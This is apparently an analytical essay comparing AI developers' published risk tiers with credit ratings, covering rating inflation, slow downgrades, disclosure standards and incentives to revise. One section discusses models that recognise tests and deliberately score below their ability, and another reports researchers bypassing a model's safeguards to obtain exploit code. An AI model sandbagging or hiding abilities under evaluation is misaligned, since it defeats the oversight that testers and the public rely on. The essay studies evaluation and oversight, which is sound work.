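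*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic wrote in public and in private about how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

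If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.2, there is a 44% chance that the true factor is above 2. The estimate would have to be about 1.67 to bring that chance down to 5%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower the 44%, but hardly to 5%, so the company expressed more confidence in public than its private evidence supported. Anthropic could still defend its rating, because its policy applies the threshold only when it determines that a model has crossed it. The rating would have been inflated under a policy that required Anthropic to rule the capability out.

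The public can't properly check METR's conclusion either. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

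### Outside results beside the developers' ratings

| Outside evidence | Outside result | Developer's rating | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's hacking challenges | Astra solved 38%, GPT-5.6 Sol 15% | Critical and High | Same order |
| Active Site's laboratory trial | No large benefit from mid-2025 models | High for GPT-5, ASL-3 for Opus 4, both as a precaution | Developers possibly too strict |
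| METR on automated research, February report | Very low risk, because of later evidence | Very low risk | Same conclusion, weak support |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, August report | Low risk, because of limited capabilities | Low risk | Same conclusion, weak support |
| METR on automated research, August report | Threshold plausibly crossed | Threshold not met | Developer more favourable |

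The developer was clearly more favourable than the outsider in only one case in this small set. That case was close, which is where leniency is easiest, and METR had extensive access to private data. A reviewer with only the public report would have read "not yet by a factor of 2" and had little reason to object. Agreement from outsiders with little access is therefore weak evidence against inflation.

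### When a model behaves differently under test

All these tests rely on a model doing its best and behaving as it would in ordinary use. But some models can recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, and a model may deliberately score below its real ability. Both problems make a model look safer than it is and so favour a lower-risk tier.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and a test detects the ability 90% of the time if the model tries. After a low score, the chance that the model has the ability falls to about 4%. If a capable model has a 20% chance of hiding the ability, the chance that the model has it after a low score is about 11%. A low score from a second tester adds less reassurance than usual, because the model may hide the ability from both testers.

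In September OpenAI revised Astra's system card to stress that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Anthropic likewise says in the limitations of its August report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes and may have stronger hidden abilities.

The blogger nostalgebraist asked whether the system card for Claude Opus 4 would have looked much the same if the model had been deceptive and Anthropic had wrongly believed its checks were sufficient. Evidence that would look the same whether or not a model was dangerous can't justify a favourable tier. A developer can provide better evidence by training a copy of a model to hide an ability and then checking whether its tests detect that ability.

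### What developers would have to disclose

An outsider who wants to recheck a tier needs to know how the developer tested the model and how it got from the results to the rating. STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in August 2025, sets out what this requires for tests of chemical and biological abilities. The developer should disclose:

| Subject | What the developer reports | What an outsider can then check |
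|---|---|---|
| Threat | Which ability the test measures, and what score would be a cause for concern | Whether the developer ignored a worrying score |
| Test | The number and type of questions, an example, and how graders marked the answers | Whether the test was too easy, too hard or badly marked |
| Model | Which version it tested, with which safeguards and tools | Whether weak testing lowered the score |
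| Results | Average scores, their uncertainty and the number of runs | Whether chance could explain the result |
| Comparison | Who the human participants were and how well they did | Whether "below expert level" means much |
| Interpretation | How the results led to the conclusion, and what would have changed it | Whether the tier follows from the evidence |

These requirements would fix several gaps in published system cards. For automated research, for instance, OpenAI would have had to state the threshold for its test on research bugs and what result would have changed its conclusion. Developers can leave out dangerous details, but they should say what kind of information is missing.

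STREAM can't reveal tests that a developer ran but never mentioned, and it can't give outsiders access to the tested version of a model, which they would need to repeat the measurement. A disclosed method may also be a poor one. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk about verifying safety claims, because companies rarely make structured, standardised claims that anyone could prove wrong, and researchers haven't settled on ways to measure the risk of losing control of AI.

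Developers could make such claims by attaching to each rule-out the probability of error that Collman and his co-authors asked for. Suppose a company states a 10% chance that each of 20 rule-outs is wrong, and an independent team later retests the same models with better methods. If the company's estimates are right, about two rule-outs should fail. If the errors are also independent, five or more would fail only 4% of the time, so that many failures would be good evidence of overconfidence. Failed rule-outs would provide the kind of evidence that defaults provide about credit ratings, without anyone having to wait for a catastrophe. The developer would need to keep the old models available and let someone else choose which ones to retest.

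## Why published ratings are slow to worsen

Outside evidence can show that a model is more dangerous than its tier implies, but the tier stays the same until the developer changes it. Similarly, a weakening borrower keeps its credit rating until the rating agency lowers it, and agencies often do so late.

### What deters a downgrade

An agency that downgrades a client may lose the client's business. S&P executives complained about this, and Herpfer and Maturana found that agencies were most reluctant to downgrade their profitable clients. A downgrade can also look like an admission of error, especially soon after the first rating, and reversing a downgrade is even more embarrassing. *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability* (Altman and Rijken, 2005) sums up the reasoning as "better to be late and right, than fast and wrong".

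A downgrade can also harm the borrower. Many loan contracts contain rating triggers, which raise the interest rate or require early repayment if the rating falls. In a 2002 Moody's survey, 87.5% of companies reported having them. *Feedback effects of credit ratings* (Manso, 2013) models how this harm affects an agency whose only goal is accuracy.

Suppose a company owes $1 billion and earns $75 million a year before interest. With a BBB rating it pays 5% interest, or $50 million, which it can afford. With a BB rating it pays 9%, or $90 million, and its owners may prefer to default. Either rating can turn out to be correct, because the rating helps to determine whether the company survives. In Manso's main numerical example, expected losses from bankruptcy are close to zero if the agency chooses the favourable rating and about 10% of the company's assets if it chooses the harsh one. A little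 bad news can also push a company from one outcome to the other, causing a sudden downgrade of several notches.

An honest agency can have good reason to hesitate before downgrading an issuer. Manso even suggests that a small fee from issuers may help by giving the agency a stake in their survival.

This defence doesn't carry over to AI, because a higher-risk tier brings safeguards that make harm less likely, whereas a worse credit rating makes default more likely. The nearest equivalent is the risk that an announcement could alert attackers to an ability before the developer has restricted it. That might justify delaying the announcement for a few days while engineers fix the problem, but not leaving the model in the wrong tier for months.

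### Stability by design

Credit rating agencies also delay on purpose. *How rating agencies achieve rating stability* (Altman and Rijken, 2004) compared agency ratings with the ratings that a statistical model predicted from companies' finances. Agencies changed a rating only when the gap between the two passed a certain size, and then closed only part of it.

In their 2005 follow-up, Altman and Rijken estimate that a company's credit has to weaken by about 1.8 notches before agencies downgrade it, and that the downgrade then reflects about 70% of the change. A company whose credit has weakened by 1.5 notches therefore keeps its grade, while one that has weakened by two notches is downgraded by about 1.4. About 5.6% of ratings changed each quarter. Without the threshold and the partial adjustment, 27% would have changed, and nearly 40% if the agencies had also looked only one year ahead.

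Rating agencies' downgrades came about half a year later than the signals from models that used public data. Over one year, the agencies' accuracy ratio was about 6 percentage points lower than that of a long-term default model. Over six years it was about 1 point higher, so the delay matters most to people who need a warning soon.

Most investors surveyed thought credit ratings changed too slowly, but when Moody's considered faster changes in 2002, the investors it consulted told it not to, because frequent changes would force them to keep buying and selling. Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher find in *Rating Through-the-Cycle* that smoothed ratings are more stable at first but prone to sudden large drops later, because the delayed changes build up.

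Upgrades came about nine months after the credit models' signals, even later than downgrades, so stable ratings aren't necessarily inflated. A company's credit can improve or weaken, so a slow rating will sometimes be too harsh and sometimes too generous. But a released AI model's weights stay the same while people find better tools and prompts for it, so its known capabilities mostly increase. Even if the delay were the same for upgrades and downgrades, it would leave AI tiers too favourable. A delay of half a year would also be much longer than the 75 days between the first Astra and its successor.

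### When the surveillance team disagreed

Some delays are harder to defend. Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* compares the work of two departments at one large agency. The ratings group dealt with the banks and gave each CDO its first rating. The surveillance group then monitored the CDO, using the same model but choosing its own inputs. The study covers 355 CDOs on which surveillance first reported within 180 days.

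| | What surveillance assumed, compared with the ratings group |
|---|---|
| Tendency of defaults to cluster | 14.9% higher on average |
| Quality of the underlying assets | At least one notch worse in 36.8% of CDOs, at least one notch better in 9.9% |
| Loss an AAA tranche must withstand | 1.6 percentage points higher, from an average of 32.5% |

These small differences mattered because many tranches had only narrowly met the standard for their rating. With the surveillance group's figures, 19.7% of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's test for AAA. The true share may have been higher, because Griffin and Tang had to use the ratings group's estimate of how much loss each tranche could absorb.

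A change in the assets between the two reports does not seem to explain the gap, which also appeared in CDOs that had already bought nearly all their assets and in those issued before the mortgage market collapsed in 2007. The surveillance group also proved more accurate. Where its clustering estimate exceeded the ratings group's by more, later downgrades were worse. The effect was modest, as a typical difference was associated with about 9% higher odds of a worse downgrade.

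Surveillance analysts were reportedly paid less and had fewer staff than the ratings group, so greater resources probably don't explain their accuracy. They also had less contact with the banks. Griffin and Tang conclude that the agency seems to have ignored its surveillance results, but the check they describe shows only that the failing tranches were still AAA when surveillance first reported, not how long the agency then waited before downgrading them.

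An AI developer could reproduce the useful half of this arrangement by assigning re-testing to people who had no part in the launch. It would also have to let them change the tier, or at least publish their result.

### What happened when leniency became more expensive

One response to slow downgrades is to punish credit rating agencies for ratings that prove too generous. The Dodd-Frank Act did this in July 2010 by making it easier for investors to sue the agencies and for the SEC to penalise them. In practice, the penalties applied only to ratings that were too generous, because investors don't sue when a company rated as junk survives.

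Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, studied corporate bonds from 2006 to 2012. After the act, the odds of a speculative-grade rating were 1.19 times as high for otherwise similar bonds. The odds of a "false warning", a speculative rating on a bond that didn't default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also reacted less to downgrades. Before the act, a bond's price fell by 1.02% on average after a downgrade, and afterwards by 0.65%. Their response to upgrades didn't change. If agencies downgrade partly to protect themselves, investors learn less about the company from a downgrade.

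False warnings are a weak measure because the great majority of speculative-grade companies survive any given year, so any increase in speculative ratings will produce more "false" ones, even if the companies deserve them. The price evidence is better, but it depends on the period used for comparison. *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam) treats the financial crisis separately, since downgrades moved prices most during it. Compared with the years before the crisis, downgrades after Dodd-Frank were more informative for simple companies and no more informative for complex ones. Part of the decline that Dimitrov and colleagues found may therefore come from including the crisis in their "before" period.

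The two studies disagree about simple bonds, but neither found that the penalties improved ratings of complex bonds, which are the closer comparison for frontier AI. Defensive ratings also harm the companies that receive them. Arthur and Rabarison (2021) estimate in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* that low-rated companies borrowed and invested less after the act than similar companies without ratings.

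Heavier liability can also make raters say less. Another part of Dodd-Frank made agencies liable as experts for ratings in a bond's official registration documents. The agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings, the market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the rule for those securities. An AI developer penalized only for setting tiers too low might rate every model High and explain as little as possible.

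### When a released model proves more capable

After a model's release, new tools, new prompts or an unexpected attack can show that its tier is too favourable. The developer then has to build safeguards while customers are already using the model. It may also have to withdraw features, restrict who can buy access, and explain why its first rating was wrong. If it has published the weights, it can't recall them.

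One revision can also force others. If Anthropic moved Mythos 5.1 to a higher-risk tier in biology, it would also have to reconsider Opus 5.5, which it had judged partly by comparison with that model.

Current rules provide some opportunities to catch such changes:

| Rules | When the developer must look again at a released model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | In each Risk Report, every three to six months |
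| OpenAI's 2025 framework | When it changes how it offers the model so much that the old reports no longer apply |
| EU Code of Practice | When it has reason to think its safety case no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models |

Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to cover every model it offers to the public. It requires earlier updates only for new or internal models that go significantly beyond those already analysed. If an outsider discovers that an old model is more dangerous than Anthropic thought, the policy doesn't require a published analysis until the next report. OpenAI's rule covers changes the company makes itself, such as letting customers fine-tune a model. The Code comes closest to covering discoveries by outsiders, but the developer still judges whether a discovery is serious enough.

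There is no documented case of a developer moving a model to a higher-risk tier after releasing it. The nearest examples are from August, when Anthropic raised its estimates of the risks from misalignment and from known chemical and biological weapons but did not change any model's tier.

The absence of adverse revisions is only weak evidence that developers are reluctant to make them. About 3% of companies rated BBB are downgraded to BB in a year. If each of the 17 models in the earlier list of designations had the same 3% chance of an adverse revision, the chance of seeing none would be 60%. If later discoveries justified an adverse revision for one model in five, the chance of seeing none would be only about 2%. The share of models for which a revision was justified is unknown, but many were probably far from a threshold, and developers replaced most of them within months.

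### When revising pays

Suppose a developer suspects that a released model belongs in a higher-risk tier. Let *q* be the chance that keeping the old tier leads to harm that a revision would have prevented. Let *L* be the total damage, *s* the share of it that the developer would bear through lawsuits, fines and lost business, and *C* the cost of revising. A developer that considers only its own losses revises if

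*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

A developer that would bear 5% of $100 billion in damage stands to lose $5 billion. If revising its rating costs $300 million, it revises only when the chance of harm is above 6%. When everyone's losses are counted, revising is worthwhile above 0.3%. Between those two figures the developer waits, though the public would be better off if it revised. The gap is actually wider, because part of the $300 million is sales that competitors would gain, which isn't a loss overall. A company also can't lose more than it is worth, so its share of the damage shrinks as the possible disaster grows.

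A short product life adds to the delay. Suppose a preventable harm would cost the developer $5 billion and has a 0.5% chance of happening each month, so that waiting costs an expected $25 million a month. If the safeguards required by a worse rating cost a fixed $100 million, they pay for themselves only if the model stays in use for more than four months. A developer that plans to replace the model in ten weeks will leave the old rating unchanged. The safeguards are more likely to be worth their cost if the next model can also use them, as it often can.

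Developers care about harm to other people, and some of their decisions are hard to explain otherwise. But a staff member who argues for a worse rating has to justify a definite cost this quarter by pointing to a small chance of disaster, which is hard even among people who mean well.

### Is candour punished?

*C* also depends on how governments, courts and competitors respond to bad news. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong cybersecurity safeguards, and gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) noted that Anthropic had warned months earlier that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in critical software. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic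 could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter didn't explain its concern in any detail. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in minimising the finding, but others could check its claim. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

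Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

The government therefore acted on an outsider's discovery, not an admission by Anthropic. Still, Anthropic had said at launch that people would probably find ways around its safeguards, and this didn't protect it. Other developers could reasonably conclude that even a minor weakness may get a product pulled from the market within hours, which gives them a reason to be careful about whom they invite to look for weaknesses.

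California's suit against OpenAI has a more mixed effect. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the July break-in at Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The suit concerns the attack rather than OpenAI's openness about it. If such suits succeed, they increase *s* and make early revision more attractive. But a company's public account of what went wrong can help the plaintiff, so its lawyers will probably advise it to say less.

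OpenAI has nonetheless accepted considerable disruption to its research. In August it paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on the models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time the company had halted any development over safety.

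The US government responded mildly to Astra's delay, and OpenAI released the model within four weeks. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily. But Anthropic, a competitor, said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

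In September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

Both decisions are good evidence that a developer will give up time and money for safety. But they came before release, when OpenAI had no customers to disappoint and no published rating to contradict. It was also selling the first Astra while it replaced GPT-6.1. Revising the tier of a model already in wide use would be a harder test of that willingness.

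Anthropic lost its models overnight after someone else discovered a problem, while OpenAI announced its own problem and largely set its own timetable. This is weak evidence that companies fare better when they disclose a problem themselves than when others expose it, because there are only two cases and the companies were on different terms with the administration.

### Making revision cheaper and earlier

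Scheduled re-rating makes changing a tier less embarrassing because the developer reviews every model on the same date instead of singling one out. If problems appear at random, reviews every six months will catch them three months late on average, and a model that lasts 75 days may never be reviewed. Other events, such as a credible outside report or a major new tool, should therefore also trigger a review. Each review also needs fresh tests, since one that reuses the launch evidence will usually arrive at the same tier. The CDO agency had scheduled surveillance but seems not to have acted on it, so the new results should go automatically to the board or an outside assessor.

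Credit agencies also use watch lists to announce that a rating is under review before they decide whether to change it. Research that Altman and Rijken cite found that ratings predicted defaults significantly better when combined with this information. OpenAI did much the same for Astra in August, when it said it couldn't rule out Critical capability and applied stricter security until it decided. Developers could do this for released models too. They might leave a model under review to avoid making a decision, so the rules could set a limit of, say, 60 days, after which the model moves to the higher tier unless the developer has ruled the capability out.

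Graduated obligations make the first step cheaper. In the earlier example, the developer needed a 6% chance of harm before it would spend $300 million. If it could begin with $30 million of extra monitoring that prevented half the expected harm, it would act at a 1.2% chance. The June order had no middle step. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each method of bypassing safeguards on four points: how much ability it unlocks, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A shared scale would let a government demand a new filter for a minor flaw and reserve suspension for a serious one, provided the developer wasn't the only one scoring.

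Protecting developers who promptly report rating errors would address their fear of admitting them. In American aviation, pilots who accidentally break a rule and report it to a confidential NASA programme within ten days can generally avoid a penalty, though deliberate violations and crimes don't qualify. An AI version could waive fines for an honest mistake in a model's original tier if the developer reported new evidence within a fixed time. Developers would then be penalised for concealment, which internal records can reveal, and would have less reason to rate every model harshly just to be safe.

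Employees also need protection, because they often see the evidence that a rating is wrong first. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible violations anonymously, bans retaliation, and provides at least one recipient for reports outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's reporting line. But this process covers violations of the policy, and a tier that was reasonable when assigned but has since become wrong may not be a violation.

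Legal protection for developers shouldn't cover compensation for victims. Waiving fines lowers *C*, the cost of revising, but waiving compensation would lower *s*, the developer's share of the damage, which would give the developer less reason to look for the problem.
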